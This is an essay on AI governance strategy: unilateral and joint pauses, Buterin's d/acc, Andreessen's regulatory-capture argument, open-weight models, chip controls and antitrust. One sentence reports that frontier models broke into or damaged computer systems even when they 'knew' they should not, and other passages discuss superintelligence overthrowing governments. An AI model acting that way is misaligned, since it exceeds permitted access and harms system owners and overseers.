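Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees with what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and humanity should be ready for a world without one. But he thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also doubts that quitting and speaking out would do much damage to Plan C. He expects moderate forms of this to help both plans, though he is unsure.

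Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander has attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. Irving (2026) suggests in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a lab could stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else paused. The lab would lose some of its lead but would not have to leave the race for good.

Plan C also requires the developer to have a lead over its competitors that it can use up. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes that Anthropic is already following a similar plan and may end up with a lead of less than a month. That is very little time to solve a problem researchers have worked on for years, even with help from extremely capable AI.

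### Why every lab would look dangerous to the others

Buterin compares Plan C to cruder calls for America to win the AI race. He finds Alexander's version wise and careful in tone, but thinks the two are basically the same argument: AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should build it before the bad guys do.

Buterin uses Alexander's earlier writing against him. In the 2010s, Alexander distinguished between weapons that work equally well for everyone, such as violence, and those that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate. He wanted people to choose the second kind, even when they felt sure of their cause. Racing to build superintelligence works as well for a reckless lab as for a careful one. Buterin asks whether the world would be better if everyone behaved the same way, and he thinks Plan C fails that test.

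If several labs followed the plan, each might see the others' faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). Suppose two labs each believe they are the careful one. To get ahead, each speeds up and keeps more secrets, which makes it look more dangerous to the other. The pause in step 1 requires them to agree on who counts as careful, but both have strong reasons to disagree.

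Buterin also questions whether the leader could stay in control under the pressure of a race, and whether anyone can align such an AI at all. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds that he doubts people outside the leader's home country would have any enforceable claim to the wealth it produced.

Instead of Plan C, Buterin would spread defensive AI tools widely so that no organisation has a decisive advantage. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", in which several jurisdictions would each physically hold part of a model's weights. Forethought's international project has a very similar safeguard, so Buterin and supporters of a single project agree on at least one way to limit whoever runs a powerful model. Workers who think frontier AI is too dangerous could resign and publicly explain why, as SURA recommends. Those who want less confrontation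 could leave quietly or move to work purely for social benefit.

In a reply on X, reproduced in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he denies that the better side should then surrender. Similarly, he does not want war, but he would not ask Ukraine to give up or its soldiers to desert. He would like all countries to disarm, but he would not ask one to destroy its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

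Pace instead imagines drug cartels planning to overthrow Mexico's government, and a militia that plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartels would presumably arrest the militia too. Alexander's examples better show why it can be harmful for one side to stop alone, but Pace's is closer to Plan C in one important way, because the militia's success would be dangerous. Ukraine can win its war without risking everyone's life, and a country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them, whereas Plan C ends with the careful labs releasing a superintelligence that they only hope is safe.

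### Whether defences would come in time

Most of the successes Buterin describes in *My techno-optimism* came after a lot of harm. London's air was even dirtier in the late nineteenth century than in the Great Smog of 1952, and it took decades to clean. The ozone layer began to recover only after governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. Balvi began in 2021, when Covid had already killed millions of people. Buterin concludes that one generation of technology often causes a problem and the next one fixes it, provided people make the effort.

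That works only if people survive to make the effort. Buterin acknowledges that a superintelligent AI that turned against humanity "may well leave no survivors". Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies this risk, are more certain. In *The Problem*, they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, which would leave nobody to learn from the first failure.

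There may also be little time to prepare. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who recently joined its board, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. No country could fit air filters in most of its buildings and replace its insecure software in a year. Widespread defences would still help against terrorists or weaker AIs, but against a superintelligence, Buterin's case depends much more on his soft pause than on any of the defences he originally listed.

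A recent warning about cryptography supports both sides. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined the US government in early December 2026 in urging a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Cryptographers had developed this defence in advance, as d/acc recommends, but the urgency implies that many systems were not yet using it. Mowshowitz adds that AI will gain abilities nobody had considered, some of which could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. If anyone could download a model able to break widely used cryptography, criminals might use it before the switch was complete. Restricting such a model to a few companies would require everyone else to trust them to report what it found and not to use it themselves.

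## Open models and the fear of government-picked winners

A country could end up with very few AI developers without merging or nationalising any of them. If only the largest companies can afford to follow safety rules, the smaller ones will drop out. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has warned since 2023 of this kind of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the established firms that lawmakers meant to restrain.

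### Baptists and bootleggers

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) compares the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists wanted the ban because they believed drink was ruining the country, while bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal alcohol. In Andreessen's comparison, the Baptists are people who sincerely expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if the law protected them from start-ups and free models.

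The Baptists give lawmakers a respectable reason to act. Lawmakers then need help with the details, and established firms have the lobbyists and technical staff to provide it. If the resulting rules require a licence that costs millions of dollars, they will keep out most newcomers but not the firms that helped write them. Andreessen thinks this can happen even when the Baptists are right about the danger, because the bootleggers can exploit their naivety.

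The worry was reasonable at the time. Three weeks before the essay appeared, Sam Altman had told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable models. OpenAI would presumably have been among the first to get a licence.

Andreessen's main historical example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. They are larger, but several did much of their growing in 2008, two years before the act, by buying failing rivals. Dodd-Frank also put stricter requirements on the biggest banks than on small ones. The example supports a weaker claim than Andreessen's, that a reform can fail to shrink the firms it covers.

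Lawmakers can also write rules that exempt small companies. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, requires AI companies to publish their safety protocols only if they earn more than $500 million a year, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Lawmakers could lower the threshold later, but SB 53 is very different from the licensing scheme that Andreessen had in mind.

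He wants no such rules. He wants large companies, start-ups and open-source developers to build AI as fast as they can, and governments to punish crimes committed with AI and use AI for defence. This plan depends on his belief that AI will not turn on people, since it is only code and has no more goals than a toaster. That belief now looks wrong, because a program can do harm without being alive. 龙 reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have broken into or damaged computer systems, some belonging to other companies, even when the models "knew" they should not.

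### Markets, speed and e/acc

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) makes a broader case against central control, taken from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. Customers and suppliers each know their own needs and costs, and prices combine this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. Applied to AGI, the argument is that the managers of a single project could not know which research would work or which uses people would value, while competing labs can try different approaches and customers can reject the failures.

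This is a good reason to expect a single project to waste money, but a weaker one to expect markets to keep the number of labs high. The manifesto says that markets prevent monopolies and cartels, but they do this best when newcomers can enter cheaply, and frontier models are very expensive to train. Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates. But Nordhaus was measuring ordinary inventions, which rivals could eventually copy, and the owner of the only superintelligence might keep much more.

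The manifesto's list of patron saints begins with "@BasedBeffJezos", the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, who founded the chip company Extropic and helped start the e/acc movement. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which he wrote with another pseudonymous author, treats technological acceleration as unstoppable and therefore something people should embrace.

Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast from Andreessen's firm, a16z. Verdon argued for speed and Buterin for his more cautious d/acc, according to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. They discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration and how open source and decentralization could spread the benefits.

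Speed by itself does little to spread power. Fast progress could help a newcomer overtake a slow incumbent, but it could also widen the leader's advantage, as Cotra fears, and the companies with the most chips are best placed to go fast. Anyone who thinks acceleration would prevent a monopoly therefore needs a further reason, and open models are the most obvious one.

### What Biden officials told Andreessen

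Andreessen says that government officials told him they wanted only a few, protected AI companies. He had been suspicious for some time, and in July 2024 he warned that President Biden's executive order on AI would create an "OPEC of AI", according to Fortune (2024). The order required developers of the very largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but it did not license anyone. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

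After the 2024 election, Andreessen described a meeting with officials to the podcaster Joe Rogan, as the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* reported, and then to the journalist Bari Weiss, in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He told Weiss that officials had said AI start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist", as quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, and that the government would instead control a few large companies. He said they also told him not to fund AI start-ups. TechCrunch (2024) pointed out that it is unclear whom he met or how the others would remember the meeting.

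Altman's account of the Biden administration differs from Andreessen's. Altman said he had been in a room with officials and other AI companies and had never heard anything like such a plan, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He doubted that the administration was competent enough to carry one out. But OpenAI would have been one of the protected companies, and Altman may not have attended the meeting that Andreessen described.

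Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that his own conversation with Andreessen had a very different tone. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he recalled Andreessen urging him to consider the advantages of the world using American AI as well as the dangers, which Sullivan thought was fair. His account does not rule out that some other official said what Andreessen remembers.

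The administration's published policy was nearly the opposite of the alleged plan. In January 2024, the administration held a meeting on how to support small AI businesses and new entrants, where participants discussed the concentration of chips, cloud storage and talent in a few companies (White House, 2024). That July, the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, advised against restricting the open-weight models then available. It concluded that the evidence was too thin to justify restrictions or to rule them out forever (NTIA, 2024).

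Officials do sometimes contradict their published policy in private, but a simpler explanation may be that an investor in start-ups mistook an official's prediction about the industry for a goal. In July 2024, Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz complained that the White House thought it knew that start-ups would be unimportant and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models", as quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. Without a record of the meeting, people who weren't there can't tell which explanation is right.

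The story still affects policy. In March 2026 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, revived it and said the officials responsible had since gone to work for Anthropic. If they did, that shows that people move between government and the labs, but not that these officials had planned a cartel.

In August 2026, Trump's own administration told AI companies that it would review closed models for security risks but not open ones, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* reports that the administration invited staff from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, to review the completed framework. Labs can volunteer a model up to 30 days before its release, and the government tests its hacking ability against classified standards. Techdirt reports that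 start-ups and outside researchers do not know the criteria, and that some people expect the secrecy to favour larger companies. A voluntary review is much milder than a licence, but large companies with contacts in Washington will find it easier to learn what the testers want.

### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open weights have a separate argument that doesn't depend on anyone in government having planned a cartel. Once people have their own copies of a model, neither the developer nor a government that took over the developer could raise the price, change how those copies behave or switch them off.

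Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, organised the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023. The statement defends open models mainly on safety grounds, arguing that independent researchers can study them and find faults that the developer missed or hid. It adds that new companies can build on open models without training their own. The signers, who included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, acknowledged that people can misuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones. They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

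Mark Zuckerberg added a commercial case in his July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He compared Meta's Llama models to Linux, the free operating system that replaced many companies' proprietary versions of Unix. He expected businesses to want to adapt models to their own needs, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. He also thought open models would be safer if they were widely available, because large institutions with more computing power could hold off small groups of criminals. He argued that keeping models closed would not stop China from getting them, because its spies could steal the weights.

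Nobody can find a secret loyalty in an open model just by reading its weights, which are billions of numbers. But outsiders can do much more with an open model than customers who rent a closed one. They can run any experiment they like on their own copy, and the developer cannot watch them or cut off their access. They can also retrain the model to remove behaviour they dislike.

The protection also depends on developers continuing to publish models. If a government merged all the labs, people would keep the models they had already downloaded but would get no new ones from the merged project. The downloaded models would soon fall far behind the project's own. They would still be useful to a journalist or a small business that wanted AI outside the project's control, but probably not to anyone who needed to defend against the project.

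A company can quickly change its mind about open models, as Meta did. A year after the letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, without publishing the weights. It introduced its newest flagship, Muse Wonder, that October. The best open-weight models now come from China.

### How far open models depend on others

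The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, ranked first among open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A lag of months is short enough to put pressure on prices, but during an intelligence explosion it could be far too long for open models to act as a check on the leader.

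The supply of strong open models also depends on a handful of companies. Most are Chinese, so an American who uses their models to escape control by Washington depends on companies that answer to Beijing. The Chinese government could forbid further releases, and the companies may stop releasing models for their own reasons. In November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

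Chinese developers also need chips that the US controls. They had been renting Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres, but a US rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licences for much of that business. Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the gap between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Open models that depend on distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, also need closed labs to sell them access, and a single secretive project might refuse.

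Washington can therefore weaken open models without passing any law against them. Their supporters have a real complaint, since chip rules, like licences, can decide which developers stay in business. But the chip rules exist to slow China, and exempting Chinese labs that publish their weights would also help China.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that sells access to a closed model can block a customer who uses it for crime, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. Users can also retrain the model to ignore its safeguards.

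Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data so that users would have less dangerous knowledge to bring out. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48.

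This is probably because hacking draws on general programming and reasoning skills, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Moonshot also published the weights on November 4, so anyone with enough computing power can now restore some of what it removed by training the model on the missing material.

In *Who Owns the Machines?* (Duncan, 2026), the software engineer Ian Duncan says the main dangers are cheap AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure and a few companies using fear to lock everyone else out. Many power and water systems use communication protocols from the 1970s and 1990s that have no encryption and often don't check who is sending a command. Open models weaken the companies' hold but make attacks on those systems cheaper, which is awkward for people who oppose both monopoly and hacking.

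Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, as Andreessen and Buterin both hope. This works well for software that updates itself overnight, but badly for a water pump that nobody has replaced in 30 years. The added danger of an open release also depends on what criminals can already get. If they can misuse a closed model nearly as easily, publishing a slightly weaker open one adds little danger. But this argument weakens as models become more capable, because a bad release could not be undone.

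### When cooperation on safety looks like a cartel

Competitors who agree to slow down their work could be acting to protect everyone's safety or their own profits, and antitrust law makes such agreements legally risky. Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Saying similar things in public is not enough to prove an agreement. A joint pause, such as the one Scott Alexander proposes in Plan C, would give subscribers a much better case, because they would be paying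 for models that improved more slowly as a result of an agreement between the sellers.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce that November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could allow labs to share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour while forbidding them to agree on prices or release dates. It would help less with a pause, because labs would have to agree on release dates.

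American antitrust law generally allows companies to ask the government to restrict their competitors. In 1961, the Supreme Court ruled in favour of railroads that had campaigned for laws to hurt the trucking industry, because antitrust law does not forbid petitioning the government. Labs that privately agreed to shut out start-ups could be breaking the law, but they could usually lobby together for a licensing system with the same effect. Antitrust law therefore offers little protection against the bootleggers Andreessen describes.

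This is partly why people argue so much about motives. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Fortune, 2025). A reporter at Semafor judged that Anthropic's leaders were sincerely concerned. He may well be right, but Andreessen's theory also allows for sincere people whose rules benefit their own companies.

Besides granting the emergency powers that Ackerman criticises, Anthropic's draft bill would require labs to undergo at least two independent safety assessments a year. 龙 reports that Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, object that such rules would burden newer developers and lead to regulatory capture. Two assessments a year would be a small expense for Anthropic but could be a large one for a company with 30 employees, so a revenue threshold like California's would answer much of this objection. Duncan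 warns that the assessors would probably come from the same small San Francisco Bay Area community as the people they assess.

Everyone in this dispute has money at stake:

- Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, so they would gain from rules that kept out cheap competitors. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic against Sacks, is a partner at a firm that invested in it.
- Meta earns most of its money from advertising. Zuckerberg's letter said openly that selling access to models was not its business, so free models cost Meta less than they cost its rivals.
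- Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer. It would have less bargaining power if a few labs, or a single project, bought most of them.
- Andreessen's firm invests in many start-ups and would lose if rules kept them out. It has also backed OpenAI and xAI, and Andreessen sits on Meta's board, so he would have a share in several of the likely winners.

The Justice Department is investigating whether partners at Andreessen's firm improperly sit on the boards of competing AI companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ investigates major Trump donor’s venture capital firm over AI antitrust concerns*. These interests make it unwise to believe anyone's account of a rival's motives without other evidence, though they don't prove any argument wrong.

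### Could free models lead to nationalisation?

In *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, July 2026), Horowitz defended open models against a growing push to restrict them. He considered open models essential for competition and security. Another argument from the same month is that they could instead lead to a government takeover of the labs.

Frontier labs need the income from each model to help fund the next. As a hypothetical example, suppose a lab spends $10 billion to develop a model and earns $1 billion a month from it after running costs, so it breaks even after ten months. If a free model that is nearly as good appears after six months and most customers leave, the lab loses about $4 billion. Investors might cover such losses once or twice, but not forever. The US government would not want China to take the lead, so it might pay for the next model itself,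 and it would probably want control in return. It might also see no reason to pay for three labs when it could merge them into one.

The argument is plausible if open models stay close behind closed ones and customers don't need the best. But some customers will pay a lot for a better model, particularly in research or programming, where a small improvement can save days of work. Closed labs also sell products and support that don't come with open weights. And developers of open models have to pay for training too. If they run short of money or chips, they will fall further behind or start charging, and the closed labs will have longer to earn back their costs.

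Even if the labs did run out of money, the government could rescue them without nationalising them. It could sign large contracts with several labs or buy minority stakes in them, as Trump has suggested, and leave them to compete. It could also protect their income by restricting open models, which would keep them in private hands but make them the protected few that Andreessen warned about.
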